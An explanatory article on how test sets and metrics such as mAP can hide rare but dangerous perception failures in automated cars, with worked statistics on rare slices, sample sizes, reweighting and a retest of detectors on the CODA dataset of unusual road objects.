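# Rare Scenarios in Test Sets for Learned Perception: How Coverage Gaps and Metric Choice Mislead Safety Claims

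## What a perception test measures and what a safety claim needs

A perception system turns a machine's sensor data into a description of what is present and where. In an automated car, it takes in camera images, radar echoes and lidar scans (lidar measures distance with laser pulses) and produces outputs such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead". In a hospital, the input may be a chest X-ray and the output a mark around a suspected tumour. Most such systems are now learned from examples rather than built from hand-written rules. To train a system to detect pedestrians, engineers feed a neural network a very large number of images in which people have marked the pedestrians, and a training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers until its output agrees with the marks.

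Developers then score the finished network on a test set, labelled data that they kept out of training. The score is often used later as evidence that the machine is safe, but it can mislead. The test set may contain few or none of the rare scenarios in which an error would hurt someone. The metric, the formula that turns errors into a score, may also average a few dangerous errors together with thousands of harmless ones.

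### From one image to hits and misses

When a car's front camera photographs a street with five pedestrians, a network called a detector locates the objects and outputs a list of boxes. Each entry gives the corners of a rectangle in the image, a class such as "pedestrian" or "car", and a confidence value between 0 and 1. The confidence values rank the boxes, but they are not the probabilities that the boxes are right. In *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out that neural networks' confidence values are typically badly calibrated unless engineers correct them.

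A person has drawn a box around every pedestrian in the same picture, and these labels count as the truth. A matching rule is used to determine whether a predicted box has found a labelled one. The usual rule is based on intersection over union (IoU), the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that do not overlap to 1 for identical boxes. Suppose a label is 50 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is the same size but 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 4,000 pixels and together cover 6,000, so the IoU is 0.67.

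Driving datasets differ in how they match detections to real objects. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) gives two example cut-offs, a minimum IoU of 50 per cent and a maximum distance of 2 metres between the objects' centres on the ground. It adds that no fixed cut-off is likely to give intuitive matches in every case. Under the 2-metre cut-off, a pedestrian detected 2.1 metres from their true position counts as both a missed person and a false detection.

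A predicted box that matches a label is a true positive (TP). A predicted box with no label to match is a false positive (FP), and a label that no box matches is a false negative (FN), in plain words a miss. True negatives have no use here. *Feature Based Methods in Domain Adaptation for Object Detection* (2024), a review, explains that leaving an absent object undetected has no significance, and in any case a picture has endless places where no pedestrian stands. Detection scores therefore build on two fractions:

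- precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of reported objects that are real
- recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of real objects that the system finds

The miss rate is one minus recall. Now suppose the detector puts six boxes into the picture. Here they are in order of confidence, with a match requiring an IoU of at least 0.5:

| Box | Confidence | What it covers | IoU | Result | Precision so far | Recall so far |
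|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | pedestrian A | 0.88 | TP | 1.00 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.90 | pedestrian B | 0.78 | TP | 1.00 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | a litter bin | none | FP | 0.67 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 0.60 | pedestrian C | 0.67 | TP | 0.75 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 0.40 | pedestrian D | 0.57 | TP | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| 6 | 0.30 | a shadow | none | FP | 0.67 | 0.8 |

Pedestrian E, half hidden behind a van, gets no box at all.

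A car cannot brake for every low-confidence detection, so its engineers choose an operating point, the confidence threshold at which the deployed detector reports an object to the rest of the car. With a threshold of 0.5, the detector reports boxes 1 to 4. Precision is then 3/4, recall is 3/5 and the miss rate is 0.4, so two of the five people go unreported. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 would add pedestrian D. Lowering it further to 0.25 would add the shadow but no more people.

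Researchers who compare detectors usually want a number that does not depend on the choice of threshold. Average precision (AP) covers all thresholds because it is the area under the curve of precision against recall. The raw curve zigzags, so the standard calculation first gives each recall level the highest precision reached at that recall or any higher one. In the example, this gives a precision of 1.00 up to a recall of 0.4, then 0.80 up to a recall of 0.8, and zero beyond that, since no threshold detects pedestrian E. The area is 0.4 × 1.00 + 0.4 × 0.80 = 0.72. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the AP values over all classes. If the same detector has an AP of 0.96 for cars, its mAP over the two classes is 0.84.

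Two versions of mAP are in common use, and *Cognitive-YOLO* (2025), a paper on the automated design of detectors, defines both. mAP@0.50 uses a single IoU threshold of 0.50. The stricter mAP@0.50:0.95 averages the results at ten thresholds, from 0.50 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. For the five pedestrians, AP drops from 0.72 at the loosest threshold to 0.40 at 0.75 and zero at 0.90, and the average of the ten is 0.37. Nobody could work out from either 0.72 or 0.37 that the detector misses two of the five pedestrians at the chosen operating point.

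### What the test data stand for

Developers divide their labelled data into three parts. They use training data to fit the network, validation data to make decisions such as when to stop training or which candidate network to keep, and test data for the final measurement.

Using a test score to predict performance in the field assumes that the test examples and the situations the system will later meet are independent draws from the same probability distribution ("independent and identically distributed", or i.i.d.). If this holds, a test set works like an opinion poll with a properly random sample. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) explains how easily the assumption fails in practice. Cameras record sequences in which neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and recording cars pass the same places repeatedly,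 so a careless split puts near-copies of the training images into the test set. Developers also tend to keep training until the network reaches its target on the test data. Each time they check the score, they tune the network slightly to that particular set, so the final score is too high.

Splitting the data carefully can solve some of these problems. Abrecht and colleagues cite Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes in which each city is assigned to only one part of the split. But careful splitting doesn't help when the world changes. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of electric scooters, which nobody foresaw. Many detection datasets do not contain them, and a detector would generally classify their riders as pedestrians.

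The choice of which distribution a driving system's test set should represent starts from the operational design domain (ODD), the stated conditions in which engineers designed the system to work. The definition from SAE, the engineering society whose vocabulary the car industry uses, includes environmental, geographical and time-of-day restrictions and the presence or absence of certain kinds of road and traffic. A car developed for highways is not meant for mountain roads, so its makers need not show that it can handle them. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) sets requirements for specifying an ODD as a hierarchy of operating conditions.

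An operational design domain (ODD) is described in words, but the detector's input is pixels. A description such as "city streets, day and night, light rain" doesn't specify what people wear, what they push or carry, or how a wet road reflects a headlight. Abrecht and colleagues say that the possible combinations of such details are practically infinite and that a detailed specification is impossible. A scene can therefore fall within the ODD and still resemble nothing in the data.

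Rare scenarios are situations inside the ODD that seldom occur. A rare scenario is safety-relevant if an error in it could cause harm. A wheelchair user crossing at dusk belongs to any urban ODD, yet a random sample of street images will contain few wheelchair users and perhaps none at dusk. Coverage is the extent to which a test set contains the kinds of situation the system will meet, with enough examples of each to measure performance. Abrecht and colleagues remark that a network may handle some rare cases well without having had them in its data, while others, such as a heavily hidden pedestrian, may be beyond what one kind of sensor can resolve. If coverage is poor, nobody knows which of these applies to a given rare case.

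### From a weakness to a hazard

Car makers have long had a standard, ISO 26262, for faults such as failing hardware and software bugs. But a detector can overlook a pedestrian without any such fault, even when every part works as built. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers this other source of danger. ISO currently lists this edition as due for revision.

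ISO describes the path to harm as a chain that begins with a functional insufficiency, which can be a gap in the specification or a limit of technical capability. This weakness is always present but has no effect until a specific circumstance on the road, called a triggering condition, activates it. The component then produces a wrong output, which ISO calls an output insufficiency. That output, alone or together with wrong outputs from other components, may cause the vehicle to behave hazardously. Whether anyone gets hurt also depends on the surroundings and on whether someone can regain control in time.

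Abrecht and colleagues illustrate the chain with an unfamiliar road sign that orders drivers to stop. The training data contained no similar signs, which is the source of the weakness. The sign by the roadside is the triggering condition. The network does not recognise it correctly, which is the wrong output, and as a result the car may not stop. If the network instead mistakes the new sign for a different sign that also orders drivers to stop, the output is still wrong, but the car stops and no hazard arises.

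Phantom objects can set off the chain, just as missed objects can. In ISO's example, an emergency-braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard.

A labelled test set gives evidence about only one link in this chain, the output, and only for the triggering conditions that happen to occur in its images. The score can't reveal the weakness if no image shows the unfamiliar stop sign. Even if an image does show it, an ordinary metric records the same error whether the car would have driven through the junction or stopped for the wrong reason. ISO 21448 requires more than this. According to Abrecht and colleagues, developers must validate that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable and keep monitoring the vehicles in operation. A test set gives evidence about unknown scenarios only to the extent that the recording cars happened to encounter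 them.

### The Bosch list of safety concerns

Willers and three fellow engineers at the car-parts supplier Bosch asked where such weaknesses in neural networks come from and which properties of the networks make them hard to assess. They listed nine "safety concerns". In the 2024 paper, two of the four and two other Bosch colleagues revised the list to fourteen.

| Willers and colleagues, 2020 | Abrecht and colleagues, 2024 |
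|---|---|
| Data distribution is a poor approximation of the real world | Limited specifiability of the ODD; insufficient coverage of the ODD; susceptibility to data biases; domain mismatch |
| Distributional shift over time | Kept |
| Incomprehensible behaviour | Kept |
| Unknown behaviour in rare critical situations | Kept, as "unknown predictions for rare cases in the long tail" |
| Unreliable confidence information | Uncertainty quantification challenges |
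| Brittleness | Kept |
| Inadequate separation of test and training data | Kept, as "leakage in the development cycle" |
| Dependence on labelling quality | Kept |
| Insufficient consideration of safety in metrics | Safety-agnostic performance evaluation |
| (no counterpart) | Idiosyncrasies of the model building process; misalignment of intention, specification and implementation |

Two of these concerns bear on the misuse of test scores, and the first is unknown behaviour in rare critical situations. Enormous numbers of scenarios are individually improbable, and some are dangerous. Willers and colleagues judge that capturing the dangerous ones by chance would take a practically impossible number of driving hours. Adding them to the test data by hand violates the sampling assumption. Engineers also cannot easily tell in advance which situations will be critical for a network, because it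 responds to patterns in the data, while people think in terms of objects and weather.

The other problem is that common metrics ignore safety. They count a missed pedestrian half a kilometre away the same as one directly in front of the car. Abrecht and colleagues call for safety-aware metrics, which weight errors by how much they could affect safety.

The later paper sorts its fourteen concerns by origin: the open world, the preparation of data, the characteristics of neural networks, and analysis and evaluation. Both of the concerns just described fall under analysis and evaluation, which the paper describes as applying to any perception component, learned or not. That seems right, and it means that a better network does not remove either concern, because the defect is in how performance is measured. The list comes from discussion among specialists, so it identifies what could go wrong.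 Experiments and crash investigations are needed to establish how often each problem occurs and how serious it is.

### Score, component, vehicle

A benchmark score, such as "the detector reaches an mAP of 0.84 on this dataset", may be sound as a statement about that dataset. Hoss and colleagues describe how such scores exist mainly to rank algorithms. The dataset's makers fix the recordings, labels and metric, and passing usually means beating earlier entries. The recordings typically aim to capture a varied set of road users, not dangerous situations. Hoss and colleagues also found that the established metrics measure average similarity to reference data, except for one that takes account of the car's planned path.

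"The perception system finds pedestrians reliably throughout its ODD" is a claim about a component. Reliability here means the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions, so someone must first specify requirements, such as how early the system must detect a person and which people matter for the car's next move. In 2021, Hoss and colleagues found no common method for real-world perception tests and concluded that safety standards mostly left the design of such tests to manufacturers. UL 4600, a voluntary standard for autonomous products, requires manufacturers to support a claim of acceptable perception with at least the rates of false negatives and false positives, and lets them choose what else to add. A score computed image by image doesn't capture whether a correct detection arrives late or a pedestrian flickers in and out of the output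 from frame to frame. A late detection can do the same damage as a wrong one, and flickering makes it harder for software to track movement.

A claim that a vehicle is safe is a claim about its sensors, perception, planning, brakes, and the people who maintain and supervise it, taken together. In June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports. Manufacturers will have to provide evidence that their system "poses no unreasonable risk", according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarizes the proposed regulation, whose requirements include a safety management system, validation in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads, a documented safety case for the entire driving task,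 and monitoring after the vehicles are in use. A perception score could be one part of that evidence.

Accurate perception does not imply that a system is safe, nor does safe behaviour imply accurate perception. A car with an excellent detector is dangerous if its planning software reacts too slowly, and a car whose camera network misses a stop sign may still stop because the sign is on its stored map. Similarly, a network may mark tumours accurately on a published set of X-rays but do worse on a particular clinic's patients and scanners. Even if it does well there, patients are no safer when radiologists ignore its marks, or when they trust it so much that they stop looking at the images it leaves unmarked.

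## Why an average over ordinary data says little about rare hazards

Suppose that 99.9% of the pedestrians a car meets are ordinary ones, upright and on foot, and that its detector misses 1% of them. The other 0.1% belong to a rare type, for instance wheelchair users at dusk, and the detector misses 60% of those. Engineers call each of these groups a slice, a subset of the data that shares some property and gets a score of its own. To get the overall miss rate, multiply each slice's frequency p by its miss rate m and add up the results:

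overall miss rate = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ = 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 60% = 1.06%

A detector that handled wheelchair users at dusk as well as it handles everyone else would score 1.00%. Missing most of them worsens that score by 0.06 percentage points.

The average score can even improve while the danger grows. Suppose an update cuts the miss rate for ordinary pedestrians from 1% to 0.9% but causes the detector to miss every wheelchair user at dusk. The overall miss rate still falls from 1.06% to 1.00%, so a leaderboard would show the update as an improvement.

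Chance variation makes the failure even harder to see in the average. If developers draw 10,000 pedestrians at random, the miss rate they measure has a standard error (its typical distance from the true value) of about 0.10 percentage points, which is larger than the 0.06-point gap they need to detect. They would need about 116,000 pedestrians to shrink the 95% margin of error to the size of that gap, and they still couldn't tell from the average which slice was responsible. Scoring the slice separately requires far fewer examples. If the test set includes just four wheelchair users at dusk, there is a 97% chance that the detector misses at least one. However, a random set of 1,000 pedestrians has a 37% chance of including no wheelchair users at dusk.

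In *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing*, Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues (2025) use the same sum for the probability that an automated car fails in a randomly chosen scenario. They call the frequencies with which scenarios occur in real use the operational profile, a term from software testing. An operational design domain (ODD) specifies conditions but not how often they occur, so the same detector can have different average miss rates in two cities that fit the same ODD.

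### How many examples a claim needs

Exposing a bad failure takes a handful of examples. Showing that a detector is good takes many more. Suppose the test set holds n examples of the rare type and the detector finds every one. If the true miss rate is p and the examples are independent, the chance of n finds in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

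(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

The rule of three states that if a detector has no misses in n independent examples, its miss rate is at most about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A detector that finds 100 out of 100 wheelchair users may therefore still miss up to 3% of them. If the requirement is at most one miss in 10,000, the developers need about 30,000 examples without a miss, or about 47,000 with one miss. If one pedestrian in a thousand uses a wheelchair, they must record about 30 million pedestrians at random to collect 30,000 wheelchair users.

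Extra video frames add few independent examples, because a detector that finds a person in one frame will almost certainly find them in the next, near-identical one. A ten-second clip at 30 frames per second contains 300 pictures of the same wheelchair user, so 100 clips yield 30,000 labelled boxes. Survey statisticians correct for such clusters by dividing the number of examples by 1 + (k − 1)ρ, where k is the size of a cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within it. With k = 300 and a correlation of 0.9, the 30,000 boxes are equivalent to about 111 independent examples, and the upper bound on the miss rate is 2.7% instead of 0.01%. Even a correlation of 0.5 leaves only about 200. For a claim about wheelchair users, the effective sample size is closer to the number of different people, places and evenings than to the number of frames.

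Correlation between frames also affects the danger itself. Liu and Feng, in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024), point out that misclassifying an object in a single frame may not matter much, but misclassifying it through a sequence of frames may lead to an accident. If a detector misses pedestrians in 10% of frames and the misses are independent, it will miss a pedestrian ten times in a row in one of every ten billion ten-frame sequences. The miss rate per frame would also be 10% if the network could not handle the appearance of one pedestrian in ten, but it would then miss that pedestrian in all ten frames.

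### Proof by mileage

The same arithmetic applies to attempts to prove a car safe by driving it. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, used as its benchmark the 2013 rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles for human drivers in the United States. To show with 95% confidence that it is no worse, an automated fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. This is the rule of three again (3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million). A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

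That figure is a lower bound because it assumes a perfect record. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20% requires observing about 96 deaths, because (1.96/0.20)² = 96. At the human rate, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Less severe events require less driving to measure. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, and Kalra and Paddock conclude that a few million failure-free miles could support a claim about injuries or crashes. They also note that the cars' safety becomes harder to measure as it improves.

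Their calculation treats the car and its surroundings as fixed. Zhao and colleagues warn that software updates and changing environments break this assumption, though they consider it a useful approximation. One of them, Lorenzo Strigini, defended the RAND result in the mailing-list thread *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025) as correct if accident-free driving is the only evidence available. But nobody has to rely on mileage alone. Zhao and colleagues discuss Bayesian methods that combine test results with earlier knowledge about the vehicle. These methods can reach a conclusion with less driving, but only to the extent that the earlier knowledge is sound.

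Large commercial fleets can eventually cover hundreds of millions of miles, but the RAND report calls for proof before release. Miles driven among the public come too late to provide it.

### Rarity and heavy tails

Liu and Feng's "curse of rarity" extends the problem from testing to learning. A neural network learns in small steps, each adjusting its parameters in a direction averaged over a batch of examples. Suppose that only safety-critical examples contribute to this average and that the rest cancel out. Liu and Feng prove that the variance, or noise, of the average is then at least 1/p times that of an estimate built from the critical examples alone, where p is the share of examples that are critical. If one example in a thousand is critical, the variance is at least a thousand times larger. The proof needs idealized assumptions, which Liu and Feng say they chose to keep the theory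 clean, so the thousandfold figure illustrates the mechanism and doesn't measure any particular detector.

They also write that the imbalance between common and critical data in driving perception often exceeds a million to one, while existing methods for rebalancing training data handle ratios below about a thousand to one. The million-to-one figure deserves some caution because the source they cite for it, the RAND calculation, uses deaths, injuries and crashes per mile and contains no labelled images.

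Whether engineers can fix rare failures one after another depends on how many kinds there are. Philip Koopman (2018), a specialist in self-driving car safety, gave two examples in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, presented at a NASA workshop. In both, a car meets an unsafe "surprise" once every million miles, and its developers test it for a billion miles. In the first, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once per 100 million miles. The test fleet meets every kind about ten times, and with luck the developers fix them all. In the second, there are 100,000 kinds, each occurring once per 100 billion miles. The fleet still meets about a thousand surprises, but nearly all are of different kinds, so the developers can fix only about 1% of the kinds. Those fixes increase the average distance between surprises from 1 million miles to only 1.01 million.

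This second world has a heavy tail, meaning that it has so many improbable events that together they make up a substantial part of what happens. In the blog post *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman argues that such a tail could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety by driving the car and fixing each failure. The car would also need a way to detect when it has met something new.

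Combinations of ordinary things add to the number of rare cases. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* (2026), Koopman describes a stop sign with a person's hand on its pole. If the pole stands in the ground, the person may be a pedestrian about to cross, and the car should stop, wait and go. If the person is holding the pole up, they are a construction worker, and the car must stay put until the sign turns to "slow". Any decent training set contains people, poles and stop signs, but it may not contain both arrangements. Koopman also reports that his team found an early perception system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included neither rain nor construction zones.

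Estimates of how heavy the tail of real traffic is are still partly guesswork. Koopman's own slide on the subject is titled "Heavy Tail Distribution(?)". Liu and Feng argue that the main difficulty is rarity and that the shape of the tail is not essential. Their argument is reasonable for measuring a failure rate, since a rate of one surprise per million miles takes just as long to measure in either of Koopman's worlds. But the shape matters for repair, because fixing the surprises found in a billion miles removes nearly every surprise in one world and 1% of them in the other.

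### Estimating how much is still unseen

A test log can help distinguish these worlds, using a method that I. J. Good published in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. The Good-Turing method estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a type not seen before. It divides the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of observations.

Suppose developers sort 10,000 pedestrian encounters into types such as "adult with umbrella, night, wet road", and 120 of the types contain a single encounter. The chance that the next encounter is of a new type is then about 120/10,000, or 1.2%. To see why, imagine removing one of the 10,000 encounters at random. Its type is missing from the other 9,999 exactly when it was the only encounter of that type, which is true of 120 of the 10,000.

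The method gives very different estimates for Koopman's examples. In the world with 100 kinds of surprise, the thousand surprises in the log include about ten of each kind and almost certainly no kind that appears just once, so the estimated chance that the next surprise will be of a new kind is close to zero. In the world with 100,000 kinds, about 990 of the thousand surprises are the only ones of their kind, so the estimate is 99%. The developers need no theory about the shape of the tail, but they do need to drive the billion miles first and have a consistent way of deciding when two surprises are of the same kind.

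An estimate of the unseen share also puts limits on the overall miss rate. *Blind-Spot Mass* (Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh, 2026) splits a model's accuracy into a part from situations with enough data and a part from situations without, each weighted by how often those situations occur. In the pedestrian example, if the detector misses 1.06% of pedestrians of known types and unknown types make up 1.2% of encounters, the overall miss rate can lie anywhere between 1.05%, if the detector finds every pedestrian of an unknown type, and 2.25%, if it finds none, and the test data cannot narrow that range.

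*Two Questions about Data-Oriented Parsing*, a 1996 paper on the computer analysis of sentences, points out that the method gives every unseen type the same estimated frequency. The method therefore can't identify which types are missing or which of those are dangerous. Its answer also depends on how finely somebody has drawn the categories. No encounter counts as new if "pedestrian" is the only type, but every encounter does if each is treated as its own type.

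Pal and colleagues demonstrate the effect with data from motion sensors that people wore during exercise and everyday activities. Their sample from a public dataset had 14 types when sorted by activity alone, 44 when they added the tilt of the sensor, and 78 when they also added the intensity of the movement. Each step put a larger share of the data into types with few examples. For two other datasets, one from wearables and one covering 275 hospital admissions, they report that about 95% of the probability lies in types with fewer than five examples. This agreement may be due more to fine categories and small samples than to the general property of machine learning that they infer from it. They sorted the 275 admissions by diagnosis code and divided the wearables data more finely than in the rest of the paper. Although the paper's title names the Good-Turing method, the calculation uses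 each type's observed share of the sample as its probability instead of a Good-Turing estimate, so types that never occurred get a probability of zero.

### Do added rare cases spoil the estimate?

One remedy is to deliberately add more rare cases to the test set. Willers and colleagues object that hand-picked additions break the i.i.d. assumption, so the score no longer predicts performance in the field.

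The objection is correct about the raw score. If half the test pedestrians are ordinary and half are of the rare type, the detector from the opening example has a miss rate of 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 60% = 30.5%, almost 29 times its miss rate on the road. But the developers know how they composed the test set, so they can correct the distortion by measuring each slice's miss rate and weighting it by the slice's frequency in the field. This gives 0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 60% = 1.06%, which is the miss rate on the road.

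Statisticians call this stratified estimation. If Wᵢ is the field frequency of slice i, m̂ᵢ its measured miss rate, mᵢ its true one and nᵢ its number of independent test examples, then:

- estimate = Σ Wᵢ m̂ᵢ
- variance of the estimate = Σ Wᵢ² mᵢ(1 − mᵢ)/nᵢ

In practice, the measured rates stand in for the true ones in the variance. The formulas show what a developer gains and loses by choosing different mixtures of 10,000 test pedestrians:

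| | Random sample | 9,000 ordinary, 1,000 rare | 5,000 ordinary, 5,000 rare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare pedestrians in the test | about 10 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Raw miss rate | 1.06% | 6.9% | 30.5% |
| Weighted miss rate | 1.06% | 1.06% | 1.06% |
| Standard error, overall | 0.10 points | 0.10 points | 0.14 points |
| Standard error, rare slice | 15 points | 1.5 points | 0.7 points |

The half-and-half mixture makes the overall estimate slightly less precise, because it uses half the budget on a slice that hardly affects the total. The 9:1 mixture barely reduces the overall estimate's precision and measures the rare slice ten times more precisely than a random sample does. The calculated variance can mislead on small slices. If the detector finds all of 100 rare pedestrians, the measured miss rate and its calculated variance are both zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. The rule of three is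 a better guide in that case, and it gives an upper bound of 3% on the miss rate.

Reweighting works only if the examples within each slice are a fair sample of that slice. If developers collect images of wheelchair users by searching for ones the detector gets wrong, they will measure far too high a miss rate for that slice, and reweighting cannot correct it. Some test sets are deliberately built this way. Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, define a good test dataset as one that gives the system problematic inputs, and they expect measured performance to drop when engineers add these inputs. This kind of test set is useful for finding defects, but its miss rate does not predict the miss rate on the road. Staged scenes can make the measured miss rate too low if the actors all cross in good light and wear similar coats.

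Reweighting also does not help with the other difficulty that Willers and colleagues raised, knowing beforehand which situations are critical for a network, because developers have to define a slice before they can weight it.

Deliberate selection is often clearly better than random sampling at finding faults. In a random test of 1,000 pedestrians, the detector has a 55% chance of never missing a wheelchair user at dusk, mostly because so few appear. If the developers instead divide the 1,000 equally among 100 types of pedestrian, ten are wheelchair users at dusk, and the chance of no miss falls to about one in ten thousand. Zhao and colleagues show that, for a fault confined to one type of scenario, equal division finds the fault more reliably when that type makes up a smaller share of road scenarios than of the test budget, while random driving does better when the type is common.

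### When nobody knows the frequencies

The stratified estimate weights each slice by its frequency, but nobody has a census of wheelchair users at dusk. If their true share lies anywhere between 0.05% and 0.5% of pedestrians, the overall miss rate varies only from 1.03% to 1.30%, while the number of missed wheelchair users per million pedestrians varies from 300 to 3,000. The miss rate within the slice is 60% regardless of its frequency. This is a good reason to report slice results separately and to give the weighted average as a range.

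*Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems* (2025) develops a formal version of such a range. Its method compares the mix of weather, road types and other features in a set of test scenarios with the mix in the field, which developers can only infer from limited data. Because several starting assumptions about the field are defensible, the method calculates the match under a set of them and reports it as an interval. Frequencies in the field also change. Zhao and colleagues mention new roads and roadworks, and they list estimating an up-to-date operational profile as an open problem.

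Developers can apply the same idea without slices by weighting each test case by its probability in the field divided by its probability in the test. This method is called importance sampling, and *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (Feng, Yan, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes its use for accident rates. In the half-and-half test set, each ordinary pedestrian has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998 and each rare one a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the weighted misses again average 1.06%.

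Importance sampling becomes unreliable when some test cases have large weights. If a tester fills 9,990 of 10,000 test cases with rare pedestrians and leaves ten for ordinary ones, each ordinary pedestrian has a weight of 999, and a single miss among the ten adds ten percentage points to the estimated miss rate. Real traffic has many variables, so a tester can easily leave some common combination with almost no test cases. Liu and Feng note that, for similar reasons, the variance can grow so much in complex scenarios that importance sampling becomes severely inefficient.

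### Counting harm instead of misses

So far every miss has counted the same. Safety engineers usually describe risk as how often a situation occurs (exposure) times how bad the consequences are (severity). Abrecht and colleagues contrast this with ordinary machine learning, where frequent situations supply more of the data but each example has the same weight, however serious an error in it would be. For a detector, a slice's contribution to the risk is its frequency times its miss rate times the average harm per miss.

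In the running example, the perception system misses 600 wheelchair users at dusk and 9,990 other people among a million pedestrians. The rare slice accounts for about 6% of the misses. If a miss does 17 times as much harm there as in the ordinary slice, the two slices contribute about equally to the risk. If it does 100 times as much, the rare slice accounts for 86% of the risk.

A ratio of that size is plausible. Many misses of ordinary pedestrians last only a frame or two, or involve someone on the far pavement, and the car has time to detect the person again. A network that cannot recognize a type of person at all may keep missing them until the car reaches them. The danger of a miss also depends on distance and speed, which safety-aware metrics are meant to include in the score.

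However, rarity alone is no reason for alarm. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems by E. Adams, who found that more than 60% of the faults were "5,000-year bugs", each of which caused a failure on average once in 5,000 years of operation. Engineers may remove many such faults and leave the system about as reliable as before. A rare slice deserves attention when a miss in it does great harm, when there are very many slices like it, or when the fleet is so large that rare encounters happen daily. Koopman makes the last point about expanding robotaxi companies, which encounter more unusual situations as they add vehicles and drive more miles in more cities.

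Nobody can measure the harm per miss exactly. Pal and colleagues propose a risk-weighted version of their own measure, but they call the weights in their example illustrative. Still, a developer often doesn't need an exact number. With the frequencies and miss rates above, the developer needs to know only whether missing a wheelchair user at dusk is more or less than 17 times as harmful as an ordinary miss, and crash data or a simulation of braking distances may be enough to settle that.

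## Retests of the same models on rare objects, new places and bad weather

The calculations so far used an invented detector. To find out how real detectors behave, researchers score a trained network on new data without changing its weights. Any drop in the score must then come from the new test set. The cause could be unfamiliar objects, another city, worse weather, a different camera, or how people selected and labelled the images. Published retests vary considerably in how well they separate these causes.

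### Rare objects on real streets

*CODA* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,500 street scenes with objects that ordinary driving datasets mostly leave out. The scenes include 5,937 labelled objects in 34 classes, such as dogs, strollers, traffic cones and barriers. To qualify, an object had to be blocking, or about to block, a path the car might take. It also had to be either outside the usual classes of driving datasets or an unusual example of one of those classes, such as a strange-looking cyclist.

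Most of the scenes come from ONCE, a collection of a million scenes from Chinese cities. That is too many to look through by hand, so a program drew up a shortlist:

1. It grouped the lidar points above the road surface into clusters and drew a box around each cluster in the camera image.
2. It discarded boxes that mostly covered buildings, vegetation or other background.
3. It ran a detector trained on millions of similar scenes and discarded every box in which that detector recognised a common object.

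The program kept about a tenth of the scenes. People then reviewed those and kept 1,057, roughly one in a thousand of the original million. The other 443 scenes came from two smaller datasets, KITTI (a German city) and nuScenes (Singapore), which Li and colleagues searched without the program.

They then tested detectors that were each trained on one of three ordinary driving datasets. They measured average recall, which is recall averaged over the same ten IoU thresholds as mAP@0.50:0.95. Average precision would mislead here because CODA labels only hazardous, unusual objects, so correct detections of parked cars would count as false alarms. In the table, "home" means held-out images from the dataset the detector was trained on.

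| Detector (training data) | Recall at home | Recall on CODA | CODA, common classes only |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet (BDD100K) | 40.4% | 12.8% | 27.5% |
| Cascade R-CNN (SODA10M) | 51.6% | 8.3% | 27.2% |
| Deformable DETR (SODA10M) | 49.4% | 7.2% | 34.6% |
| Sparse R-CNN (Waymo) | 49.8% | 10.1% | 29.5% |
| Cascade Swin (Waymo) | 49.0% | 5.4% | 21.8% |

No detector scored higher than RetinaNet's 12.8%, and Li and colleagues concluded that truly reliable detection was "probably still far from reach". But poor detection only partly explains the low score.

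The class list explains much of the drop. More than 90% of the objects in CODA belong to classes outside the common ones. A detector trained on SODA10M is taught only six classes, and its training treats every dog and traffic cone as background, so it learns to ignore them. CODA counts any box in the right place, whatever class the detector assigns, but a detector that has learned to ignore cones is unlikely to draw a box around one. The last column is the fairer retest because it covers only pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles. The ordinary detectors found between 19% and 35% of these, compared with 40% to 53% on their original test data.

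The selection could also have lowered the score, since step 3 removes common objects that a good detector recognises and keeps the ones it missed. The appendix by Li and colleagues gives separate results for the Chinese scenes, the only ones that went through the program. RetinaNet's overall recall is lower on those scenes than on CODA as a whole, at 10.2%, but its recall for common classes is slightly higher (30.1% against 27.5%). The same is true of common-class recall for 16 of the 19 detectors with a common-class score. So the program doesn't seem to have made the pedestrians and cars harder than hand-picking did. Hand-picking still looks for unusual examples, however, so 27.5% doesn't represent recall for pedestrians and cars in general.

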